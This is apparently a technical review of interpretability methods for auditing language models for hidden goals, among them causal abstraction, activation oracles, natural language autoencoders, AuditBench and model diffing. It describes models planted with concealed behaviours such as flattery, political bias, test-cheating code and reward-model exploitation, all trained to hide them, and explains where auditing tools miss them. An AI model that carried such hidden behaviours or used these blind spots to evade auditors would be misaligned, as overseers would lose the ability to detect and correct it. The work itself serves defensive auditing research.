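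Soares's story suggests a further gap. The system in it sends genuine requests on a carefully chosen day and never makes a false statement, so a lie detector has no assertion to check. The detector could at most catch the system later, if someone asked why it chose that day and it gave a false reason.

The proposal still has considerable value. Angelou and Smith's argument applies to detectors built from an understanding of mechanisms, and Smith granted that a probe trained on examples of bad behaviour might not need to solve the problem they raise. The lie-detection results of Moustafa and colleagues partly support both sides, since their probes did well only with the right training examples.

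### What heuristics need in order to pursue a goal

A goal made of heuristics could persist in new situations that combine familiar parts, but it might not if the parts themselves are new. OthelloGPT predicts legal moves in games that were not in its training data, with an error rate of about 0.01%, because new positions consist largely of familiar local patterns. It would have no rules for extra squares on a larger board. Few of a language model's conversations are new in every respect, so a large collection of heuristics could produce the same tendency across most of its ordinary use.

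Reaching a distant goal is harder, because small errors accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and each habit picks the right step 95% of the time, all 20 will be right only about 36% of the time:

$$0.95^{20}\approx 0.36 .$$

A system can do much better than this if, after an error, it heads for the same target from its new position. To do so, its heuristics must respond to a shared variable, which in the maze network is the position of the cheese. If the mouse takes a wrong turn, the heuristics can still use that position to steer it in the right direction, even if no part of the network has planned a route.

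A shared target is therefore enough for simple pursuit in open surroundings. If the mouse must first move away from the cheese to reach it, the network also needs some information about where each path leads. In Sokoban, where mistakes can be permanent, a network needs to predict the effects of its actions several steps ahead. Weighing one target against another requires a common scale, but this doesn't have to be an internal variable. Separate habits can each raise or lower the logits of possible actions, which are then compared at the output.

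Suppose a model tends to tell users what they want to hear. It might have separate habits of praising poems, approving code and agreeing with people who say they are doctors. If each habit responds to its own cues, the tendency may not extend to a user who wants an opinion on a tax return. But it can extend to the first tax return the model sees if all three habits respond to an estimate of how disappointed the user would be.

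An auditor would probably label the shared variable "user may be disappointed" and regard it as harmless, since a model also needs it to break bad news politely. But it is part of a goal encoding because many habits use it to favour approval over accuracy. The worst case for a feature-based audit may therefore be a harmless-looking variable that coordinates many harmless-looking rules. A goal made of completely separate habits would be harder to find, but it should also break down sooner in unfamiliar situations. This weakness is less reassuring for models that reason in writing, because many otherwise separate habits can respond to the same written conclusion.

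### Methods that could find the shared variable

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it might show one habit and miss the pattern that connects it to the others. Nikankin and colleagues could see the rules because they measured each neuron on a grid of about 90,000 pairs of numbers. An auditor would need a similar grid of situations that systematically varies what the user wants, what is true and what is at stake. Using the method of Naganna and colleagues, the auditor could then rank the neurons that favour flattery separately for poems, code and tax returns, look for a shared set, and test whether copying its activations from one subject to another also transfers the tendency. Little overlap would suggest separate habits, although different neurons can also write to the same direction.

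If the auditor has a candidate variable, changing it is a more direct test. Feucht and colleagues changed the internal sum and correctly predicted which month the model would name. An auditor could similarly change the model's estimate of whether the user will be disappointed, or its belief about whether anyone will review its work, and predict how its choices will change in several unrelated tasks. If they all shift in the predicted direction, the tasks share the variable. The test also fits Angelou and Smith's account of strategic deception, because a strategic deceiver should act differently when its beliefs about other people change, while a model that flatters everyone by habit should not. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the belief elsewhere, as the maze network does with its target.

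It is also possible to infer goals from behaviour alone. A common approach assumes that a system chooses actions that serve its goal more often than actions that don't. If $Q_g(s,a)$ measures how well action $a$ serves goal $g$ in situation $s$, the probability of choosing $a$ is

$$P(a\mid s,g)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\big),$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable pursuit of the goal. The observer then asks which goal makes the observed choices most likely.

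During the maze network's training, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner nearly always required the same moves, so even a million observations would hardly have changed the odds between the two goals. A maze in which the goals require different turns is far more informative. If a mouse with either goal would turn towards it 90% of the time, one choice changes the odds by a factor of nine, and three choices favouring the same goal change them by a factor of 729. But if the mouse turns towards the cheese three times and towards the corner three times, the odds return to where they started. Neither goal describes this network, although an observer might conclude that more data is needed. The useful question is what distinguishes the mazes in which the mouse chose the cheese.

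## Why a more flexible decoder does not settle the matter

If a network represents the four seasons as points on a circle, no linear probe can separate the two seasons in which the clocks change from the other two, but a simple nonlinear decoder can. An auditor could therefore train a small neural network to search the activations for a hidden goal that linear tools miss. But a sufficiently flexible decoder can find a goal whether or not the model has one. Auditors usually intervene on the activations to check that the model uses what a decoder reads, but a flexible decoder can pass that test even when the model has no such goal.

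### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction defines precisely what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Each variable in the algorithm must correspond to some part of the network, and changing that part must affect the network's output just as changing the variable affects the algorithm's.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a circuit with four inputs, each 0 or 1. The circuit sets $B_1$ to 1 if the first two inputs match and $B_2$ to 1 if the last two match. Its output $C$ is 1 if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. A slightly simplified version of their matching network has four neurons in its first layer:

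$$n_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad n_2=\text{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad n_3=\text{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad n_4=\text{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

The rest of the network computes $y=|n_1+n_2-n_3-n_4|$, and $y=0$ stands for $C=1$. The neurons $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both zero exactly when the first two inputs match, so together they should correspond to $B_1$.

An interchange intervention tests this. The experimenter runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies the values of $n_1$ and $n_2$ from the source run into the base run, and lets it continue. The experimenter then does the same with $B_1$ in the circuit and compares the network's output with the circuit's.

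| Run | Inputs | $B_1$, $B_2$ | $C$ | $n_1,n_2,n_3,n_4$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Base with $B_1$ from source | | 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The circuit predicts an output of 1, which neither input produces by itself, and the network does output 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's output matches the circuit's prediction. This example has 256 input pairs to test.

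In a language model, a variable rarely has neurons of its own. Researchers therefore look for an alignment map, a reversible function $\phi$ that translates the activation into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They swap those coordinates and translate back:

$$\mathbf{h}'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{base}}),\,\phi(\mathbf{h}_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

The usual method, distributed alignment search, trains $\phi$ until the network's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's. Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to rotations, and so assume that each variable lies in a flat subspace.

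With other maps, a match is harder to interpret. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that stores $B_1$ and the final answer $C$, but never $B_2$. A map can recover $B_2$ by checking whether $B_1$ and $C$ are equal. If an experimenter changes this recovered $B_2$ and translates the change back into the circuit, the stored answer changes as it would in the first circuit. The second circuit therefore passes the test for an algorithm that compares the last two inputs separately, but only because the map makes the comparison.

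### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem is general. If any reversible map is allowed, every network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that one could number them. This is true of all finite texts.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost always holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding.
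- At every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm: each variable gets a neuron, in the right order, and every layer has at least one neuron to spare.
- The network gives the correct answers.

They build the map one layer at a time. Actual inputs produce only countably many activations at each layer, but there are uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give each activation a different number in every new coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and with it the input. The input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so each coordinate can stand for whichever variable the experimenter chooses.

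After a swap, some coordinates come from one input and some from another, a combination that usually does not occur in normal use. The combination still determines what the algorithm would output, and the map translates it back into an activation that makes the network give that output. By the third assumption, there are enough such activations to use a different one for each combination, so the map remains reversible.

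The map is in effect an enormous lookup table that already contains the algorithm's answers. For the small circuit, it would need at most 256 entries. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that an experimenter could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on new ones.

### Networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps to see how far the problem arises in practice. Their maps were reversible neural networks, which they could make more flexible by adding or widening layers.

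They first used a small network that does the same task as the circuit, but with vectors of four numbers instead of single digits. With linear maps, the algorithm that computes both comparisons fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which might suggest that the network no longer used the comparisons by then. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect at every layer. The most flexible map also reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

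The maps failed on one algorithm, which copies the first vector and computes the rest in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with every kind of map, so a trained map cannot match every algorithm. However, further tests suggested that the network contained the necessary information and that the maps were too small to use it.

For the second task, Sutter and colleagues had Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one internal variable, for whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps could align the algorithm with models of all sizes. The alignment was perfect even for models with random weights, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models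 after training.

The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers had nearly perfect accuracy before, during and after that point, so its accuracy could not be used to tell when the model had learned the task. The accuracy of a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's performance.

### What a match is worth to an auditor

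Suppose a decoder reports a certain goal with probability $q$ if the model has it and with probability $f$ if it doesn't. A positive report multiplies the odds that the model has the goal by $q/f$. If an alignment map can be made to fit any algorithm, both probabilities are 1 and a match doesn't change the odds. An ordinary decoder is more informative, but even with $f = 0.05$, an auditor who tests a model for 100 goals it lacks should expect about five false positives.

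The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, but those are the ones an auditor most needs to tell apart. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" give the same output, so interventions with unrestricted maps would confirm both. They would also confirm both that a chatbot is helpful because it favours good answers and that it is helpful because it favours high scores, as long as good answers always score highly. To tell such goals apart, the auditor needs to either restrict the map or test situations where the goals lead to different behaviour.

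### Checks on a flexible decoder

Researchers had a similar argument about probes several years earlier, and some of the checks they proposed then also apply to alignment maps.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, in which a researcher gives each word an arbitrary label and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and arbitrary labels with 95%, its success on parts of speech is weak evidence about what the model encodes. A large gap is stronger evidence, though it still doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found.

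Other researchers have limited a probe's complexity or measured it, either by comparing it with the probe's accuracy or by calculating how briefly the correct labels could be stated with the probe's help. This penalises a decoder that does most of the computation itself. But nobody knows how much complexity is too much, because that depends on how the network encodes information, which is what researchers are trying to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, in which linear maps can miss nonlinear codes but unrestricted maps make the test meaningless.

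Held-out interventions are the most useful check for an audit. Sutter and colleagues' map for the sentence task had low accuracy when tested on names absent from its training data. It had evidently learned something about particular names, not a general variable for their order. An auditor could fit a map for a suspected goal on medical questions, then test on programming questions whether swapping the supposed variable has the predicted effect. However, a goal made of narrow habits could fail this test even if each habit is real.

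An untrained network is a useful baseline because it has no goals, so any goal a decoder finds there is a false positive. But a decoder that passes this test could still misclassify an ordinary ability of the trained model as a goal. A similar model without the suspected goal would be a better comparison, if the auditor can get one.

Philosophers have faced this dilemma too. As Geiger and colleagues recount, an early theory held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping connects the system's states to the computation's, but a series of triviality arguments convinced many philosophers that this was too permissive. Geiger and colleagues ask which mappings should count, and argue that the question is best approached through generalisation and prediction. On this view, a match must predict what the network will do in new cases. That seems the right standard for an audit,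 and the lookup table would fail it. However, the standard does not specify in advance how varied the new cases must be.

### Spurious matches with linear maps

Going back to linear maps doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs into groups and one that changes the output, and make them look like one causal variable.

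Their example is an imaginary rule that a verb should be plural if its subject is a woman. No competent English model follows it. Suppose the activation contains a number $g$, which is −1 for men and 1 for women and has no effect on the verb, and a number $n$, which makes the verb plural when it is positive. For "the man" and "the woman", both singular, $n=-1$. Suppose also that the alignment map uses the coordinates $g$ and $n-g$. An experimenter who copies $g$ from a sentence about a woman into one about a man must keep the other coordinate, $n-g$, fixed. Since $g$ rises from −1 to 1, $n$ also rises from −1 to 1, and the model writes "are". The experiment appears to show that a gender variable controls the verb, but the alignment map created that connection.

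Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists if the inputs separate clearly enough along one direction and the other direction controls the output reliably. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1b, they found a map that made the false gender rule work.

A second case could have misled a careful researcher. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, so one might naturally suppose that it has a variable for carrying a one. If it does, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should lower the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce this effect reliably, but it could be produced by a slightly more flexible map that also allows any linear change to two of the rotated coordinates.

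However, when the researchers removed those two dimensions, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1%. They acknowledge that self-repair could hide part of the effect, but they found further evidence by moving the activation around the plane and recording the answers. Problems with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. For agreement between a noun and its verb, by contrast, singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs. The researchers could also use the carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry would never do.

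An auditor who copies a suspected goal variable from one conversation to another should also remove it and see whether the associated tendency disappears. If it doesn't, the model may have a backup mechanism that produces the tendency, or the auditor may have constructed a variable that the model doesn't use.

### Lenses that read out words

Some decoders give their results in words, so an auditor doesn't have to define a variable first. The simplest is the logit lens, published in 2020 by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last activation by a matrix $W_U$. The logit lens applies the same step to the activation of an earlier layer:

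$$\text{logits}_\ell = W_U\,\mathbf{h}_\ell ,$$

apart from a rescaling. The auditor reads the tokens with the highest logits. This needs no training, but it assumes that the earlier layer already stores words in the same format as the last.

A Jacobian lens, such as the one Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, accounts for the layers between layer $\ell$ and the output. The Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to $\mathbf{h}_\ell$. It describes how small changes at layer $\ell$ affect the last activation, so $W_U J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is a linear estimate of which words $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ promotes later on. If the auditor uses one average matrix for all texts, the estimate has the same limitations as any linear probe and cannot identify the clock change from the stored season. If the auditor computes a new matrix for each activation,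 the estimate is reliable only for small changes to that activation.

Both lenses always rank some tokens highest, even when an activation contains nothing that a single word could express. They are well suited to finding a secret word, but not a tendency to favour approval over accuracy, because no token stands for that tendency.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle can answer whole questions. It is a copy of the audited model that researchers have trained to take activations as part of its prompt. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation $\mathbf{v}$ at a placeholder in the oracle's prompt by adding it to the oracle's own early activation $\mathbf{h}$ there:

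$$\mathbf{h}'=\mathbf{h}+\|\mathbf{h}\|\,\frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}.$$

The prompt then continues with a question, such as whether the text is positive.

They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about the instructions a chatbot received. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that come before or after the ones whose activations it receives. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training took the equivalent of 10 hours on one high-end processor.

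The oracle can process the activation through all its remaining layers, so it doesn't depend on a concept having a direction. But it must have learned to decode that kind of encoding from its training examples, none of which concerns hidden goals. The formula also discards the activation's overall length.

Even so, oracles found information that was not in the text. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations, which is based on the logit lens. When models followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. But in one of three such tests, the oracle did worse than the best method without access to activations, which has the model continue a user's message that begins with words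 like "The secret is".

In another test, models learned invented facts about 100 fictional people, and the oracle received activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. Oracles for open models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35% of the time. The oracles had not been trained on activations from these retrained models.

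An auditor would still have trouble relying on a single answer from the oracle. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong and tends to answer even when its confidence is low, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. It will therefore probably name a goal if an auditor asks which secret goal a model has.

Correct answers can also mislead because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Given activations from a game of secret roles, it could report deception only because the rules mention hidden loyalties. An auditor can check for this by giving the same question and the plain text to an ordinary language model. If that model does equally well, the activations added nothing. The test with fictional people avoids the problem because someone's favourite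 food can't be inferred from their name.

The same paper proposes improving the training conversations, using activations from several layers and positions at once, and strengthening the injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from improving the task that needs no labels. These changes should make the oracle more accurate, but an auditor would still need an independent way to check its answers.

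### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which, unlike an activation oracle, is trained without questions whose answers are known. Like an SAE, it encodes an activation and then reconstructs it, but the encoding is English text. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short description, and another copy, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction.

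Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe the procedure and object to how people interpret its results. The distance measure doesn't require readable English, so the researchers first trained both copies on Claude-written summaries of the text before each activation. They then trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for small reconstruction error and penalizing it for drifting from its original style. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60–80% of the variance in the activations at one layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model.

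The method has some impressive results. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. The descriptions showed that the model treated one such user as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In another test, an AI auditor used these descriptions to study a model of the kind Anthropic built for its auditing game, which exploits errors in reward models. The auditor found the cause of the model's behaviour without seeing its training data, which auditors using SAEs had not managed.

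The descriptions also contain invented details, and the rate of invention did not fall during training. To test what the reconstructor relies on, the researchers deleted individual claims about the text. Deleting true claims increased the error most, and deleting false claims on a related subject increased it more than deleting unrelated ones, though both trends were noisy. A false claim can therefore help the reconstruction if it is close to the subject.

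This is the basis of Šekrst and Geld's objection. They distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains its role. A description can score well on reconstruction if its words lead back to the right vector, even if they explain the vector's role incorrectly. Suppose a description links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The mention of apologetic words may be enough to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would barely change the score.

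The objection seems correct, and it matters most for claims about goals, which nearly always concern a state's role. Anthropic's researchers recommend looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that auditors lack such confirmation where they need it, because nobody has an independent record of a production model's hidden objective or of its belief that someone is testing it. Interventions on prompts and activations did move the measured signs of such a belief in the expected direction, but a state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks would have responded the same way.

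An auditor can test a description's claim about a goal without a record of that goal, by testing what the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld go too far if they mean that such claims can't be tested at all. They suggest a method that Anthropic's researchers had already used on a rhyming poem. The descriptions suggested that Claude was planning to end a line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the line then ended with "mouse". An auditor could edit a claim about a goal in the same way and see whether the model's choices change in several unrelated tasks. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the reconstruction score never supported the claim. If the choices do change, the auditor has evidence of a causal effect, though the added vector might simply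 work like a new instruction.

A description that mentions no goal is harder to interpret. If a goal accounts for 0.1% of the variance in the activations, omitting it lowers the fraction of variance explained by at most 0.001, for example from 0.700 to 0.699, so training offers almost no reward for mentioning it. An SAE neglects weak signals for much the same reason. A better decoder also could not guarantee a complete search, because theorists have shown that, in the worst case, no efficient inspection can find every planted behaviour.

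## Fifty-six models with planted behaviours and the tools that found them

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often the available tools find a hidden behaviour in practice, which a worst-case proof does not show. They planted hidden behaviours in 56 language models, gave an AI investigator 13 sets of tools, and counted how often it identified the behaviour with each set. The best tools used only the text the models produced, and SAE features helped very little.

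### The models and the investigator

The models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, a model might favour Russia's interests when it discusses foreign policy, or give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic.

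Half of the models learned their behaviour from transcripts of an assistant displaying it, mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. The other half were trained on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, similar to those in Anthropic's auditing game.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. They therefore trained every model against confessing, in one of two ways. In the milder version, the model imitated answers that another model had edited to remove the confession. In the stronger version, it also learned to avoid the original confessing answers. Each behaviour appears in four models, one for each combination of training data and version.

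The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must submit ten guesses. A run succeeds if another language model judges that any of the ten describes the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model in each configuration, so a tool's overall success rate is an average over 896 runs.

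### Success rates by tool

| Tools available | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatic inputs | 58.0% |
| User sampling with automatic inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with automatic inputs | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without automatic inputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the audited model continues raw text instead of answering as a chatbot. In user sampling, it writes the user's message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer that the investigator has started. These techniques did not help when the investigator had to write every input itself, but they worked well when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the investigator received all the results.

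Most of that improvement came from document-trained models. Text completion with automatic inputs succeeded on these models in 86.6% of runs after the milder training against confession and in 82.6% after the stronger training. The technique suits them because they learned about their behaviour from the same kind of raw text.

Five of the tools read or changed activations: SAE features, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. On document-trained models with the milder training against confession, these white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On transcript-trained models with the same training, the rate stayed at about 34%. After the stronger training, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on transcript-trained ones. This is surprising because the training targeted what the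 models wrote, not their activations.

SAE features helped little on any of the four types of model, but the investigator could use them in only one way. The tool ran the audited model on 50 fixed, generic prompts, took the 50 most active features at each token of one layer, and removed features that seemed merely grammatical or did not fit together. The investigator could not look up the features behind a strange answer it had already seen, which was the most helpful use of them in Anthropic's auditing game. A preference for Russia's interests may also leave no trace on prompts unrelated to foreign policy.

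The type of training mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% of runs on transcript-trained models with the stronger training. On those transcript-trained models, 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

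Some audits may have missed the planted behaviour because the model seldom showed it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 smaller AuditBench models, based on Qwen3-14B, with prompts that should trigger the behaviour. Only seven showed it more than half the time and at least 20 percentage points more often than the original Qwen model. In Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests, all the Llama models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama, but that is a weaker requirement.

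### Two behaviours that needed a tool

In a few cases, one tool made a large difference that the overall rates don't show. For example, one planted behaviour is scepticism about regulating AI, which the model expresses only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained model with the milder training, the investigator identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAE features. Features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the model's answers showed that it opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields.

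Feature-based audits are meant to produce this kind of success, but other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, and text completion and prefilling with automatic inputs each succeeded in 15. The model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to adjust the tools, including the filter for SAE features, so the SAE result may be somewhat inflated.

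The other case is the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. With chat alone, the investigator rarely found this, because it had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. None of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write users' messages, it often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, in effect reproducing part of its training data. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both of which had the milder training.

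### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged the tools' output directly, without an investigator. Some tools produced evidence of the planted behaviour but did not help the investigator find it. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

The investigator often used its tools poorly or ignored them. It never tried ordinary text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill answers, it often chose openings that the model would probably have written anyway.

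Misleading output also drew the investigator away from better approaches. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator followed these leads. Transcripts from Petri, a separate auditing program that tests models in many prepared scenarios, mostly about sabotage, had a similar effect. After reading Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model only about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

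An investigator can see relevant evidence and still fail to identify a behaviour. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns the answers the tests expect. Its active SAE features included one for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for this kind of cheating. With another model, Petri's text summaries described growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which the investigator mistook for sycophancy.

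The direct tests of the tools are also easier than an audit. In one of them, a language model that knows the planted behaviour decides whether a tool's output points to it. A feature for the format of programming problems looks like a strong clue to a model that knows what was planted, but an auditor who doesn't know would have to pick it out from hundreds of features, most of them irrelevant.

*NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* shows a similar gap for natural language autoencoders. A model that read their descriptions of activations never identified the behaviour of writing exploitable reward functions, even though the descriptions scored 0.34 on a test for strong evidence of it. The stronger training against confession almost completely prevented identification from the descriptions, but the evidence scores did not fall much. The white-box tools' poor results after that training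 may therefore come partly from how hard their output is to interpret.

A more capable investigator might narrow the gap, since Haiku 4.5 was already a small model when Sheshadri and colleagues chose it. But human auditors given a long list of plausible labels would have some of the same trouble.

### Changes concentrated in one direction

An auditor who has the original model as well as the audited one can examine what training changed. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* does this with the weights. For each weight matrix, subtract the original from the audited version and write the difference as

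$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

The terms have the same form as the subcomponents in parameter decomposition, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the strength of each. The method keeps only the strongest term of every matrix and adds it to the original weights. The auditor then questions the resulting model.

The stable rank measures how concentrated a change is:

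$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

If the singular values are 10, 4 and 3, the stable rank is 1.25, because the first value dominates. If there are five equal values, the stable rank is 5. AuditBench's training method allowed stable ranks of 64 or more, but in one document-trained model most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

The post suggests that the strongest term holds the planted behaviour and the weaker terms hold the training against confession, so that dropping the weaker terms lets the model confess again. To test the method, the researchers put 15 questions to each reduced model and gave the answers to GPT-5, which made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. The success rate was 85–98% on document-trained models, depending on the training against confession, but 18–38% on transcript-trained ones. For instance, the researchers asked the model that favours Anthropic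 researchers about its quirks. The full version answered vaguely that it hedged too much, while the reduced version answered that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations.

These figures are not directly comparable with AuditBench's, because GPT-5 is a different investigator from Haiku 4.5 and the method needs the original weights. The post acknowledges that its explanation is unverified. A simpler explanation also fits the results. Removing the training against confession can at best make a model confess as readily as it did before that training, and the transcript-trained models seldom confessed even then.

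A workshop paper on the method, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, describes the behavioural changes as "geometrically concentrated". It also presents a second method that matches this performance without access to the weights. This method compares the audited model's token probabilities with those of a reference model and exaggerates the differences while generating text, which brings out words that the audited model would normally suppress. The reference can be the original model or one given a prompt about safety.

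Concentrated changes are a reason to think AuditBench makes audits look more effective than they are. If training adds a behaviour mainly along one direction in each matrix, the behaviour is not spread over the many weak changes that a feature-based audit could miss. Sheshadri and colleagues have a related concern that narrow training changes a small and interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make their models easier to audit than models in which a behaviour emerges more diffusely.

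The model from Anthropic's 2025 auditing game gives this some support. Its weight changes have much higher stable ranks. With only the strongest term of each matrix, GPT-5 identified none of the 52 reward-model errors. With either two or three terms it identified three, and with three it also began to mention reward models. This was a brief test on one model, though, and a low stable rank is limited evidence because a change along one direction in each of hundreds of matrices can still affect many computations, and it could strengthen habits that the original model already had in a diffuse form.

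### Whether diffing needs a model's internals

The original model can be essential to such methods. *Watch the Weights* (2025) had already used the strongest directions of weight differences to detect backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a hidden trigger. Detection was perfect on five models with planted backdoors, but on only two of them when the researchers analysed the audited weights without subtracting the original ones. On another, the method flagged 6.7% of prompts with the trigger and 9.7% of harmless prompts, which is no better than chance.

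Other methods compare activations instead of weights. One averages the change in activations over unrelated text and translates it into words. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), this depends on a very noticeable signal and works less well when the training data contain unrelated material. Half of the conversations used for AuditBench's transcript-trained models were ordinary, which may be one reason these models are hard to audit. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that nobody had compared the weight-based and activation-based methods, so it is not yet clear which are better.

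Having a language model read the two models' answers is a strong alternative. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods using answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In one, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and a further step grouped and summarised them. In the other, a separate reader model with an SAE processed the answers, and the method selected the features that were active much more often for one model than for the other. The two methods were about equally accurate on new prompts.

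The SAE descriptions were more literal. A preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version, and the SAE method described this difference as more frequent pipe and hyphen characters. When the researchers compared a model trained on risky financial advice with the original model, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

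Neither method discovered that a third model had learned to assume its user was a woman. The model never stated this assumption in its responses to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues point out that a method limited to a model's output cannot find a difference that the output does not show, and that access to the model's internals might have helped. Their SAE method processes text with a separate model, so the comparison does not test SAE features of the audited model itself, but it does set a baseline that a white-box method should exceed.

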